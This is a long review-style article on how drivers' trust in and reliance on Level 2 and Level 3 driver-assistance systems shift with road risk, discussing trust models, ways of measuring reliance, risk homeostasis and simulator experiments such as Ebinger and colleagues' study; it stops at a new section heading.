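# How drivers' reliance on driver-assistance systems varies with driving risk

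## Driver assistance, trust and reliance

Driver-assistance systems handle part of the driving, mainly steering and speed control, while a person stays in the driver's seat. Drivers tend to rely more on these systems when the road feels safe, and to watch more closely or take back control when it feels dangerous. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found this pattern in a simulated car whose drivers were free to watch videos. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what the driver was responsible for at the time, which varies by type of system.

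### What the systems do and what the driver must still do

The two main driver-assistance functions are adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind slower traffic, and lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Lane keeping assistance, by contrast, only nudges the car back when it drifts towards the line.

The usual classification of these functions is a scale from the engineering body SAE, running from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves lane keeping assistance off the scale because it acts only momentarily. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, classes adaptive cruise control or lane centring alone as Level 1, and both running together as Level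 2.

At Level 2 the person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. They must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are all Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, and the person may do something else until the system issues a takeover request. They must also notice serious failures in the vehicle itself, such as a burst tyre.

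Level 3 cars are still rare. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, approved for sale in 2022, at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Volkswagen's Chinese arm has started testing a Level 3 system in Hefei and plans deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. General Motors will introduce its "eyes-off" system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. So nearly everyone who uses these functions on the road today uses a Level 2 system, while much of the experimental work on risk and reliance concerns Level 3.

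Under SAE's scheme, the level belongs to whichever feature is running, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. The system's design determines the driver's role, whatever the driver does. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, found that drivers were often unsure of their responsibilities and overestimated what the car could handle. Labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which SAE's scale does not contain, probably add to the confusion.

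### Trust, reliance and the loop between them

Most research on the subject starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which in a car means keeping the system on, watching less and not intervening.

Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See objected that these definitions confuse trust with other reasons people use a machine. A driver with aching arms, for example, may turn on lane centring without trusting it much. To separate trust from these other reasons, they used a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if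 circumstances allow.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust, or too much trust, can lead to misuse, which means relying on the machine when it does not merit it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust, or too little trust, can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

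In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance form a feedback loop. A driver who sees the car hold its lane through a bend trusts the system slightly more, so at the next bend the driver leaves it on and perhaps glances at a phone. Reliance in turn affects what the driver observes. A driver who distrusts the system and turns it off can't see how it would have performed, so trust has little chance to grow. One who trusts it a great deal checks it less often and may miss small errors, so trust can keep rising. Two drivers whose trust differs only slightly at first may therefore end up with one driving manually and the other hardly supervising the system.

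Trust also has inertia. In earlier laboratory work with operators of a simulated plant, Lee and Neville Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changes. In its simplest form such an equation reads

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is current trust, T* is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. After a fault, T* drops and trust falls towards it, quickly at first and then more slowly. When the machine recovers, trust rises along the same kind of curve. Their time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. The size of τ matters for drivers because traffic can turn dangerous in seconds, and trust that takes minutes to adjust will be out of date for much of that time.

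Driving conditions affect drivers' reliance on assistance systems in two ways. Heavy rain, for example, can make a system perform worse, and so make it less trustworthy. Conditions also affect how much risk drivers perceive, which influences their decision to rely on the system, along with trust, workload and confidence in their own skill.

### How researchers measure reliance

Lee and See treat reliance as switching a machine on or off, though they say this is a simplification. Researchers who study driving mostly want to know about the degrees of reliance in between, and each way of measuring them misses something.

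The share of a trip driven with the system on is the easiest measure to collect, because the car can log it for months, but it does not distinguish a driver who supervises with both hands on the wheel from one who is answering email. A low share may only mean that the route had few suitable stretches or that the trip was too short to make setting up the system worthwhile.

In a takeover, the driver takes the driving task back from the system. Ebinger and colleagues had their simulator record every disengagement, but a count alone doesn't show why the driver took over. The driver may have seen a hazard, wanted to overtake, or reached the exit. Takeovers requested by the system need to be counted separately, because they show that the driver complied with a signal and give little evidence of whether the driver would have stepped in without one. A count of zero does not prove blind reliance,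 since the driver may have checked at every bend and found no need to act.

Gaze is a closer measure of monitoring. Ebinger and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to measure how drivers divided their looking time between a video and the driving task. But the share of time spent looking at each doesn't show how long each glance lasted. A driver who looks away for thirty seconds and back for thirty has the same share as one who alternates every second, but is in far more danger at Level 2. For this reason, *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) recorded both how often and how long drivers glanced at the road. Neither measure shows whether drivers took in what they looked at.

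Secondary tasks are easy to see on video, but how often drivers do them while using Level 2 systems means little without a comparison to manual driving. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, an on-road study, cites several papers in which people took up secondary tasks more readily with automation active. It also cites an analysis that found observable distraction in 52% of normal baseline driving. A report that half of all Level 2 drivers were distracted might therefore not show any effect of automation.

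The position of a driver's hands and feet indicates how ready they are to act. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, put 25 drivers through near-collisions in a simulator and scored their hands from 1 (both at rest, off the wheel) to 5 (at least one at the top of the wheel). The simulated car behaved identically for everyone, and only the instructions made it Level 2 for one group and Level 3 for the other. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, which the researchers interpreted as lower trust at Level 2. But they had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, so the scores may largely reflect obedience to instructions.

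The most direct test of reliance is to make something go wrong, or seem to, and watch what the driver does. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter in the rear seat secretly controlled a car presented as partially or conditionally automated. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. The researchers inferred trust from this behaviour rather than from a questionnaire. But the car's manoeuvre was correct, so not intervening was the right response, and some drivers may have been too startled to move. A real system error, such as a drift out of the lane, distinguishes good supervision from bad much better, but it works only a few times per participant because people who have seen one failure start to look for the next.

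### Two cases that the measures handle badly

A driver who watches a video for four seconds at 110 km/h on a motorway travels about 120 metres without looking at the road. With a Level 2 system on, the driver is still responsible for watching the road, so the glance is misuse even if nothing happens. With a Level 3 system working within its conditions, the system monitors the road and the driver must notice and respond to takeover requests, so the glance is permitted use.

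Drivers who look at the road less on a quiet stretch are using a Level 3 system as its makers intended, but with a Level 2 system they are neglecting their job of watching the road. Eye-tracking data can be the same in both cases, so applying a result from one level to the other requires an argument, which has to allow for drivers who are mistaken about which level they are using.

A driver using a Level 2 system can watch the road constantly and still leave the decision to brake entirely to the car. For example, the driver may see a stopped lorry ahead, assume the car has detected it, and wait for the car to brake. A gaze measure would rate this driver as fully attentive. In test-track trials, some drivers supervising an automated car ran into an obstacle they were looking at. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier work in which higher trust went with longer takeover times and with drivers failing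 to act at all. Monitoring therefore has to include a readiness to conclude that the car is wrong, which eye trackers don't measure.

### Why trust ratings and behaviour come apart

If trust guides reliance, drivers who say they trust the system more should watch the road less, and some studies find that they do. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, which combined eye tracking with a measure of sweating, found that participants who reported more trust in an automated vehicle monitored the road less, and that the relationship was strong. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) found that higher trust went with more and longer looks at displays inside the car.

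Other studies find little or no link between trust and drivers' behaviour. Ebinger and colleagues cite three driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring, and two that did not. In the experiment by Petkac and colleagues, hand position differed clearly between the two groups but trust ratings did not, and the two measures were almost unrelated. The only significant correlation was the opposite of what one would expect, as Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher on the wheel. I would not give much weight to either the weak overall relationship or this one correlation. With roughly a dozen drivers in each group, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

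What drivers say about a system can differ from how they use it for several reasons. The most basic is that trust is only one influence on the decision to rely on the system. A driver may trust adaptive cruise control and still take over because braking by hand feels smoother, or distrust lane centring and leave it on at the end of a long day. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more sharply among drivers in a familiar city, who could fall back on their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

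The timing of questionnaires may also affect how closely reported trust matches drivers' behaviour. Petkac and colleagues compared hand positions in the seconds around a collision alert with questionnaires that drivers completed after the whole series of scenarios. They suggest that memory of the tense moments had faded by then, but offer no direct evidence for this. Ebinger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a single spoken rating eight times per drive, but one number cannot show whether a driver doubts the steering, the braking or the whole car.

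The two questionnaires that Petkac and colleagues used appear to measure only weakly related aspects of trust, so a behaviour could easily correlate with one but not the other.

Risk can change how drivers behave even when their trust in the system stays the same. A driver might rate their trust in the system the same on a dry, empty motorway as in heavy spray behind a lorry, but still watch the road more in the spray because missing a system error there would have worse consequences.

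## Risk in the traffic, risk in the system, and risk as drivers feel it

Safety engineers describe the risk of an event by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

The product of probability and severity is an expected value, meaning the average harm over many repetitions. For driving, it helps to express the probability as a rate per hour, so that risk is expected harm per hour. Severity can be measured in any unit, such as the cost of a dented bumper, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

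He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, distinguish operational or actual risk from perceived risk, the danger that a person using the automation feels. The studies they review link low perceived risk with feeling relaxed and comfortable, and high perceived risk with cautious behaviour. Drivers can act only on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk.

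With a Level 2 system, harm also depends on the driver, because a system that needs help does no damage if the driver helps in time. Expected harm per hour is then

H = λ × m × S

Here λ is the number of times per hour that the driver needs to intervene, m is the share of those occasions that the driver misses, and S is the severity of a miss. If the driver never intervenes, m is 1 and the harm per hour is λ × S.

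### Why a quiet road can be riskier than a busy one

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | City traffic at 30 km/h | Empty motorway at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| System needs the driver | once in 2 hours | once in 200 hours |
| Severity of a missed intervention | 1 | 200 |
| Expected harm per hour if the driver never intervenes | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The motorway is twice as bad, though it almost certainly feels safer. A driver who uses the system for five hours a week in each place has to step in two or three times a week in the city, but only about once in nine months on the motorway. From months of uneventful motorway driving, the driver learns that the system copes, but not how bad the one exception would be.

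The ranking depends on the severity figure. At these intervention rates, the motorway is riskier only if a miss there does more than 100 times the damage of a miss in the city. A car at 130 km/h has about 19 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. If harm rose only in proportion to energy, the motorway's risk would be about 0.1 per hour and the city's would be five times higher. Harm to the people in the car rises faster than that, since a crash at 130 km/h often kills them, while a bump at 30 km/h seldom injures them. But a severity of 1 for the city leaves out harm to pedestrians. Real values would differ by car and by road, so the example shows only that a quiet road can be the riskier one.

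The unit of risk matters as well. Risk is 0.017 per kilometre in the city and 0.008 on the motorway, so someone choosing a route to cover a fixed distance should prefer the motorway. But someone deciding whether to look at a phone for the next minute should compare the risk per unit of time.

### External and internal risk

A system may need help because of what is happening on the road or because of its own shortcomings. In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) call uncertainty from the driving situation external risk and uncertainty from the automated system internal risk. For example, a lorry driver who changes lane without looking is an external risk to nearby cars, while a car that brakes for shadows has an internal risk whatever the traffic.

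Outside the laboratory, traffic risk and system risk usually rise together. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, note that raindrops and snowflakes reflect the millimetre waves that many emergency braking systems use to detect obstacles, and that glare and shadow interfere with cameras. A driver who watches more closely in a storm may therefore be reacting to either risk.

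Separating risk in the traffic from risk in the system takes an experiment that changes one while holding the other constant. *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, in which 37 licensed drivers used a simulator under all four combinations of high or low system reliability and high or low visibility.

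Petersen and colleagues had described a similar design three years earlier, with 36 drivers. The two papers share four authors, so the earlier one is probably an early report of the same experiment, and they should not count as independent confirmations. The earlier paper describes the set-up more fully. The simulated car held its speed and lane on a divided highway, and occasionally a stopped vehicle appeared ahead. About eight seconds before the car reached it, a voice announced the stopped vehicle and told the driver either to take control or that no action was needed, depending on which lane the vehicle was in. The car could not steer around a vehicle blocking its lane, so the driver had to brake or steer.

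Meanwhile the drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os. They earned a point for each correct answer and lost 25 for a collision or an automatic emergency stop, and the best scorers won cash. The car's functions resembled those of a Level 2 system, but the researchers encouraged drivers to look away and warned them when they had to act, which is closer to the driver's role at Level 3.

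To raise internal risk, the researchers made three of the ten warnings in a drive false. These came at the second, third and fifth encounters, because earlier work had found that early failures damage trust more than late ones. To raise external risk, they added fog, which cut visibility from about 1,000 feet (14 seconds of driving) to about 500 feet (7 seconds). After each drive of roughly ten minutes, the drivers rated the system on five seven-point scales, including how far they could count on it to do its job.

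Low reliability reduced drivers' trust in the system, and trust grew over time when the system was reliable. Low visibility had no significant effect on trust in either the preliminary data from 27 drivers or the later analysis by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues.

The behavioural results concern the strength of the link between trust and what drivers did. Drivers who trusted the system more did better on the secondary task, and this link was stronger when the system was reliable. Visibility did not change it. Drivers who trusted the system more also monitored the road less, and this link was weaker in poor visibility. Reliability did not change that one. As a simple equation,

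monitoring = a − b × trust

where a is how much a driver with no trust at all would monitor, and b is how steeply monitoring falls as trust rises. Fog made b smaller. In clear weather, knowing a driver's trust told the researchers a fair amount about how much that driver watched the road, and in fog it told them less.

A smaller b in fog could mean that trusting drivers looked up more often or that doubtful drivers looked up less, so it does not by itself show that drivers watched the road more. The first is the more natural reading, because drivers who trust the car have more attention on other things that they can return to the road when visibility drops. It would also fit drivers whose trust stays the same while their behaviour changes.

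The lack of an effect of fog on trust makes sense given the study's design. Fog shortened the driver's view but left the car's steering and warnings as good as before, and the trust questions were about how well the system did its job, so a well-calibrated driver had no reason to rate it lower. Petersen and colleagues had thought that external risk might raise trust, because people who feel vulnerable rely on whatever help they have. The warning was also more useful in fog, where it came just before a stopped vehicle appeared, than in clear weather, where a driver could spot the vehicle about six seconds before the warning. Influences that raised and lowered trust could have cancelled each other out, and 37 drivers are too few to exclude a small effect in either direction.

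Internal risk in this experiment also covers only false alarms, which interrupt drivers and lose them a few points on the touchscreen but don't put the car in danger. A missed warning about a stopped vehicle would be more dangerous and harder to notice, because the driver learns of the error only on reaching the obstacle. Drivers trusted a system less when it annoyed them with false alarms, but this may not hold for a system that is usually silent and occasionally wrong.

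### Distrust of the situation and distrust of the car

Perceived risk divides in a similar way into situational risk, the danger a person sees in the circumstances, and relational risk, the danger they see in depending on this particular system. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, reviewed the few studies of both. Perceived situational risk affected whether people behaved as though they trusted the automation, and perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust itself. They also argue that trust is relevant only where risk exists or someone believes it does, so an experiment in which nothing can go wrong doesn't measure trust.

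*No Risk No Trust* (2019) reports two experiments on these kinds of perceived risk in highly automated driving. In the first, participants judged nine driving scenarios, and how risky they found each one depended on the type of traffic and on abnormal behaviour by vehicles. The second experiment varied the danger of the situation and what participants read beforehand about the system's reliability. Participants who had read that the system was highly reliable and who drove in a low-risk situation trusted it most and perceived the least relational risk.

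Here the situation did seem to affect trust, unlike the fog in the Michigan simulator. This may be because vehicles behaving abnormally give the automated car something difficult to respond to, and people can judge its ability from its response. Fog on a road with well-timed warnings doesn't provide that evidence.

What drivers are told about a system in advance may also lose its influence quickly. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) manipulated people's beliefs about the risks of automated vehicles before they experienced any driving. The manipulation changed their initial trust in the vehicle, but it had no significant direct effect after the driving scenarios, when whether the vehicle had performed reliably mattered much more. First-hand experience is usually better evidence than a briefing, but as the motorway example shows, a system that needs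 help once in 200 hours will look perfect to nearly everyone who tries it.

### Danger and difficulty

Workload, the mental effort that a task requires, can be high even when risk is low. Parking in a tight space takes more attention than driving on an empty motorway, but a parking mistake typically scrapes the paint, while a mistake on the motorway can kill. A busy junction raises both workload and risk, so if drivers put their phones down there, the reason may be fear, or they may simply have too much else to look at.

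Road tests have trouble separating risk in the traffic from risk in the system. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), people used a car with lane keeping automation on real roads while doing secondary tasks. When road conditions were more challenging, they paid less attention to those tasks and trusted the system less. Whatever task they were doing, most of them looked up as the car approached a curve. The researchers interpreted this as concern about how the car would handle the curve. That is plausible, but drivers also look into curves out of habit, because they have to steer there when driving manually.

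Changing the speed on a given road affects how severe a crash would be more than how complex the scene is. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021) compared 30 km/h with 50 km/h and found no significant difference in how much drivers said they trusted the automated system, although crash energy is nearly three times as high at 50 km/h. But both speeds are slow enough to feel safe to most drivers, and trust in the system is not the same as a sense of danger.

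Fog helps separate the effects of risk and workload because it raises the danger without adding vehicles, signs or pedestrians for the driver to keep track of. If anything, it leaves less to look at. Petersen and colleagues also asked drivers about perceived risk and workload separately after every drive, so an analyst can check whether a change in behaviour follows one or the other. When a study makes a scenario riskier by adding traffic and doesn't measure workload, it is unclear which of the two drivers are responding to.

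### What makes an event feel dangerous

In a motorway simulator, He and colleagues measured how much each feature of an event adds to perceived risk. Their 25 participants monitored a Level 2 system at 100 km/h. About once a minute an event occurred ahead, usually a car joining from a slip road and cutting in between the participant and the vehicle in front, which then braked to 60 km/h. The researchers varied the gap that the merging car left (5, 15 or 25 metres) and the strength of the braking (2, 5 or 8 m/s², the last being close to an emergency stop). In a tenth type of event, the vehicle in front braked hard without a merge. Each driver experienced all ten types twice. After each event, they rated aloud, from 0 to 10, how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

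The equation that best predicted the danger ratings was

perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 × log(gap) − 0.201 × B − 0.038 × Y + 0.470 × G

The gap is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, B is the braking of the vehicle ahead (a negative number, so harder braking raises the result), Y is the number of years the participant has held a licence, and G is a gender term that raises women's ratings by about half a point. Only six participants were women, so the gender term is unreliable.

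If the logarithm is natural, halving the gap adds about 1.7 points to the rating, whether the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 10 or from 10 to 5. Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 adds 1.2 points, and twenty more years of driving experience subtract about 0.8. The gap alone accounted for 40% of the variation in individual ratings, and all four terms together accounted for 49%. When the ratings were averaged across participants, the equation matched them almost perfectly, so it describes what people find dangerous on average much better than how much danger a particular driver will feel.

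Almost the same features predicted trust. The best predictor was time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. Trust ratings fell as this time got shorter. Drivers with more experience trusted the automation more, but *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* found slightly lower trust among experienced drivers, so neither result is strong evidence. Trust was about 0.4 points higher the second time drivers met an event. Across individual events, the correlation between perceived risk and trust was −0.65.

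Some researchers think that perceived danger lowers trust, others that low trust makes events seem more dangerous. He and colleagues do not claim to know which is right. Their experiment also mixes external and internal risk, because the simulated car reacted to the merging vehicle only once that vehicle's centre had crossed the lane line. They chose this late detection as typical of current systems. A driver who lowered the trust rating after a tight merge may have been blaming the other motorist or, reasonably, the car's slow reaction.

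Trust changed less than perceived risk did. Twelve of the 25 participants rated their trust at 7 or above after every event except the most critical one, a 5-metre gap with the hardest braking. On a questionnaire, average trust rose from 6.8 out of 10 before the drive to 7.9 after the drivers had seen the system cope with 20 alarming events. Their average willingness to hand control to the system stayed at 6.6.

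The experiment measures which events feel dangerous and how dangerous they feel. It can't show how drivers divide their attention, because everyone had instructions to monitor the automation, and a question about danger every minute would keep most people alert.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected many more ratings in a less realistic way. They had 2,164 people watch short clips online of an automated car in 105 scripted motorway events, including hard braking ahead, other cars merging, and the automated car itself joining the main road. Participants rated the most dangerous moment of each clip, giving 141,628 ratings in total.

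A single rating per clip doesn't show how perceived risk changed during the clip, so the researchers estimated how it rose and fell during each event. They assumed that perceived risk rises quickly with each manoeuvre and then declines more slowly, a pattern they took from a separate simulator study in which 25 people reported perceived risk continuously on a handset. They took the timing of each rise from the script. In a test on nine simulator events they had set aside, the estimates typically differed from the handset ratings by about 0.29 points on a ten-point scale.

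A single rating of a drive's risk can miss how long the risk lasts. In two clips of hard-braking events, the estimated peaks in perceived risk were nearly the same, at 5.4 and 5.1. In the first clip, the automated car followed the vehicle ahead closely the whole time, and perceived risk also averaged 5.4. In the second, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, and the average was 2.8. A questionnaire about how dangerous each drive was at its worst would give the two clips similar scores, although a driver responding to perceived risk would have reason to watch the road throughout the first and only briefly in the second.

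The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the estimated curves from the vehicles' movements. On events not used in training, its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two formulas based on physics. To find out which inputs mattered, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. As expected, predicted risk rose with the braking needed to avoid a collision, closeness to neighbouring vehicles and speed.

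The weight of these inputs changed within an event. At a medium level of risk, signs of conflict such as required braking and closing speed carried 58% of the weight while perceived risk was rising, compared with 43% while it was steady. Spacing and speed regained importance as risk fell. Shapley values describe how the network used the inputs, and only indirectly how the viewers judged risk. The viewers also could not brake and were in no danger.

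Both models calculate perceived risk mainly from the movements of nearby vehicles. Uncertainty about what another vehicle will do next also contributes, according to He's dissertation, *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*. A driver who judges danger by these cues will feel almost none at 130 km/h on a motorway with no other vehicles in sight, even if there is a stationary lorry beyond the next rise. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, a study of a Toyota Corolla on public roads, likewise distinguishes latent hazards from the risks that drivers plainly perceive.

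### Do drivers keep perceived risk constant?

In his theory of risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature. In Liu and Hiraoka's account of the theory, drivers compare the risk they perceive with the level they find acceptable. They behave more riskily, perhaps by speeding up, when the perceived risk is below that level, and take more care when it is above. The acceptable level depends on what drivers expect to gain and lose, and perceived risk depends partly on confidence in their own skill, so two people on the same road can settle at different speeds.

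In manual driving, drivers adjust to risk largely by changing their speed and distance. A Level 2 system controls both once the driver has set them, which leaves attention as the easiest thing for the driver to change. Liu and Hiraoka extend the theory to assisted driving by adding the driver's trust in the system. Drivers who trust the system perceive less risk and, if the theory holds, compensate by watching the road less. The theory would also predict Ebinger and colleagues' finding that drivers watched the road more when it felt dangerous.

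Actual risk can vary even when a driver keeps perceived risk constant. Suppose, using the invented figures again, that a driver accepts 0.1 units of harm per hour and correctly judges that an unsupervised system would cause 0.5 per hour in the city. The driver can miss one intervention in five and stay within that limit, because 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1. Suppose the same driver thinks an unsupervised system would cause only 0.2 per hour on the motorway, when it would actually cause 1.0. Missing every second intervention seems acceptable, since 0.2 × 0.5 is also 0.1. The actual harm is 0.5 per hour, five times what the driver meant to accept, yet the driver would feel equally comfortable in both places.

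Risk allostasis, a later theory from the psychologist Ray Fuller, has no fixed target level of risk. Drivers try to keep the feeling of risk within a preferred range, which shifts with circumstances. Someone late for a flight tolerates more risk than the same person on a Sunday outing. A model by Varotto and others, described by He and colleagues, applies the idea to adaptive cruise control. The driver switches the system off when perceived risk becomes unacceptable and otherwise leaves it alone.

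Their own data loosely fit a threshold of this kind. All 25 participants met the same set of merges, but only seven ever braked, and those seven reported higher perceived risk and lower trust than the rest in most types of event. The other 18 did not intervene as their perceived risk rose. This counts against a strict thermostat model, though participants may have tolerated more risk than they would on a road because they knew they were in a simulator and had been told to watch the automation.

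Older evidence is more consistent with drivers keeping the risk they feel at a constant level. A 1964 study by Taylor, which He and colleagues cite, recorded drivers' skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. The rate of responses was 50 times higher during driving than during quiet sitting, but it did not vary with traffic conditions. This could be because drivers slow down in difficult traffic until it feels no worse than an open road, or because skin conductance picks up the general strain of driving but is too crude to register differences in traffic.

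The main objection to risk homeostasis is that if drivers fully made up for every improvement in safety, seat belts, better brakes and straighter roads would have left the number of accidents roughly unchanged. Deaths per kilometre and per head of population have fallen a long way in most rich countries since the 1970s. A defender can reply that people's acceptable level of risk fell over the same period, but nobody can measure that level apart from the accidents it is supposed to explain, so the theory can be made to fit any outcome and can't be proved wrong. Fuller's movable range is more realistic about people, but it has the same problem unless the researcher says in advance what will move it.

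Drivers also lack the information to regulate their actual risk. Most go for years without a serious crash, so they cannot sense whether the chance of one has doubled. They can regulate only the risk they feel, which depends on gaps, closing speeds and braking. Despite both objections, drivers may still partly compensate, offsetting some of the safety that a system gives them, and they may do so more on roads where little seems to be happening. Measuring how much they offset requires experiments that vary the danger and record where drivers look.

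## Experiments comparing reliance under low and high risk

Ebinger and colleagues compared reliance under low and high risk in 40 drivers who had little or no experience of automated driving. Each drove the same 33 km of simulated motorway three times in a car with a Level 3 system, taking about 15 minutes each time. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet while the system was on, and could take over whenever they thought it necessary. The researchers told them nothing about the system's limits, to see how people adapt without preparation.

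In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked reliably. The researchers designed the second drive to feel dangerous, with heavy rain, poor visibility, and four moments when the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking. Drivers also believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
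|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42.5% | 27.4% |

Takeovers increased from about one every 11 minutes to one every four and a half minutes. All three differences are far larger than chance would produce, but the takeover comparison covers only 34 of the drivers and the gaze comparison only 33, based on the tests' degrees of freedom.

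Drivers also differed greatly in how much they watched the video. The standard deviation of looking time on the video was 19 percentage points in the high-risk drive, so a driver one standard deviation above the average watched it about 46% of the time in heavy rain, more than the average driver did in sunshine. The level of risk therefore only partly predicts whether a particular driver is watching the road.

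### What made the drivers more careful

The high-risk drive differed from the low-risk one in weather, in the car's behaviour and in what the driver stood to lose. The experiment can't separate their effects, but some of its details suggest that the car's swerves caused much of the difference in reliance.

Drivers took control an average of two more times in the second drive than in the first, and the car swerved four times. Taking control at half of the swerves would account for the whole increase, even if drivers otherwise behaved exactly as they had in the sunny first drive. The average trust rating may also understate how much drivers trusted the system between swerves. The researchers asked for ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so four of the eight ratings came just after the driver saw the car make a mistake.

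The third drive shows that errors alone can have this effect. It had no added rain and no threat to drivers' pay, but the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell, and they watched the road more. These swerves were much larger than the earlier ones, so the result does not show how much a slight swerve contributes.

Rain probably did less to lower trust. In the experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, fog alone had no significant effect on trust. The two studies are consistent if drivers lower their trust mainly when they see the car perform badly. The comparison is imperfect, because a voice announced each stopped vehicle in the fog experiment, while drivers in the rain in Ebinger's study had no such announcements and may have wondered whether the car could detect what was ahead. The threat to drivers' pay could have raised or lowered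 reliance, since it gave them a reason to watch for trouble but also gave those who thought the system drove better than they did a reason to leave it on.

The difference between these causes matters in practice because drivers who respond to rain will start watching before anything goes wrong, while those who respond to swerves will start after the first one, which on a real motorway may be too late.

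All 40 drivers did the low-risk drive first, because collaborating researchers had other questions that required a fixed order. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their hypotheses, since people usually trust and rely on automation more as they use it. Instead, the drivers trusted and relied on it less in the second drive.

The reply is convincing for trust, which fell by almost two points on a seven-point scale, but less so for behaviour. By the second drive, people may have grown bored with the videos, learned how easy it was to take over, or guessed from the repeated questions that the experiment was about trust. Any of these could have increased takeovers or road-watching without a change in risk. The reply also depends on trust carrying over from the first drive, but the researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the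 system, which would have reduced this carryover.

The researchers told drivers that they could do other things while the system was on but remained responsible for driving safety. That responsibility gave them more reason to look up than users of real Level 3 cars would have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those cars.

### How trust recovered after the car failed

For the third drive, the researchers split the participants into two groups of 20. One group experienced the two strong swerves early, at about 4 and 9 km, and the other experienced them late, at about 22 and 27 km.

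In the early group, trust dropped after the first failure. It was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the following ratings until it had fully recovered. Drivers also looked at the road more when the failure began, but they returned to their earlier habits about as quickly as they had changed them. By the end of the drive, they were monitoring no more than at the start.

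Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell quickly and recovered more slowly. Under Lee and Moray's differential equation, which has a single time constant, trust would fall and recover at the same pace, so matching this result would require a longer time constant for recovery. Ebinger and colleagues explain that a failure immediately contradicts a person's mental model, their understanding of what a system does and why, while fitting the failure into a new model takes time. This is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's mental model.

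Full recovery within a single drive may not be good calibration. The car had left its lane twice in a quarter of an hour, so the drive as a whole still gave drivers reason to doubt it, but they seem to have given most weight to the last few minutes, which were free of errors. Ebinger and colleagues are more concerned that drivers who hesitate to rely on a working system lose its benefits for a while.

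They had also expected an early failure to damage trust more than a late one, because drivers with more experience of the system would understand the failure better. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. With 20 people per group and such varied reactions, the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point larger drop after a late failure to a 12-point larger drop after an early one. The experiment therefore gives little support to the expectation, but it does not rule out an effect of timing.

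### Cruise control in traffic and roadworks

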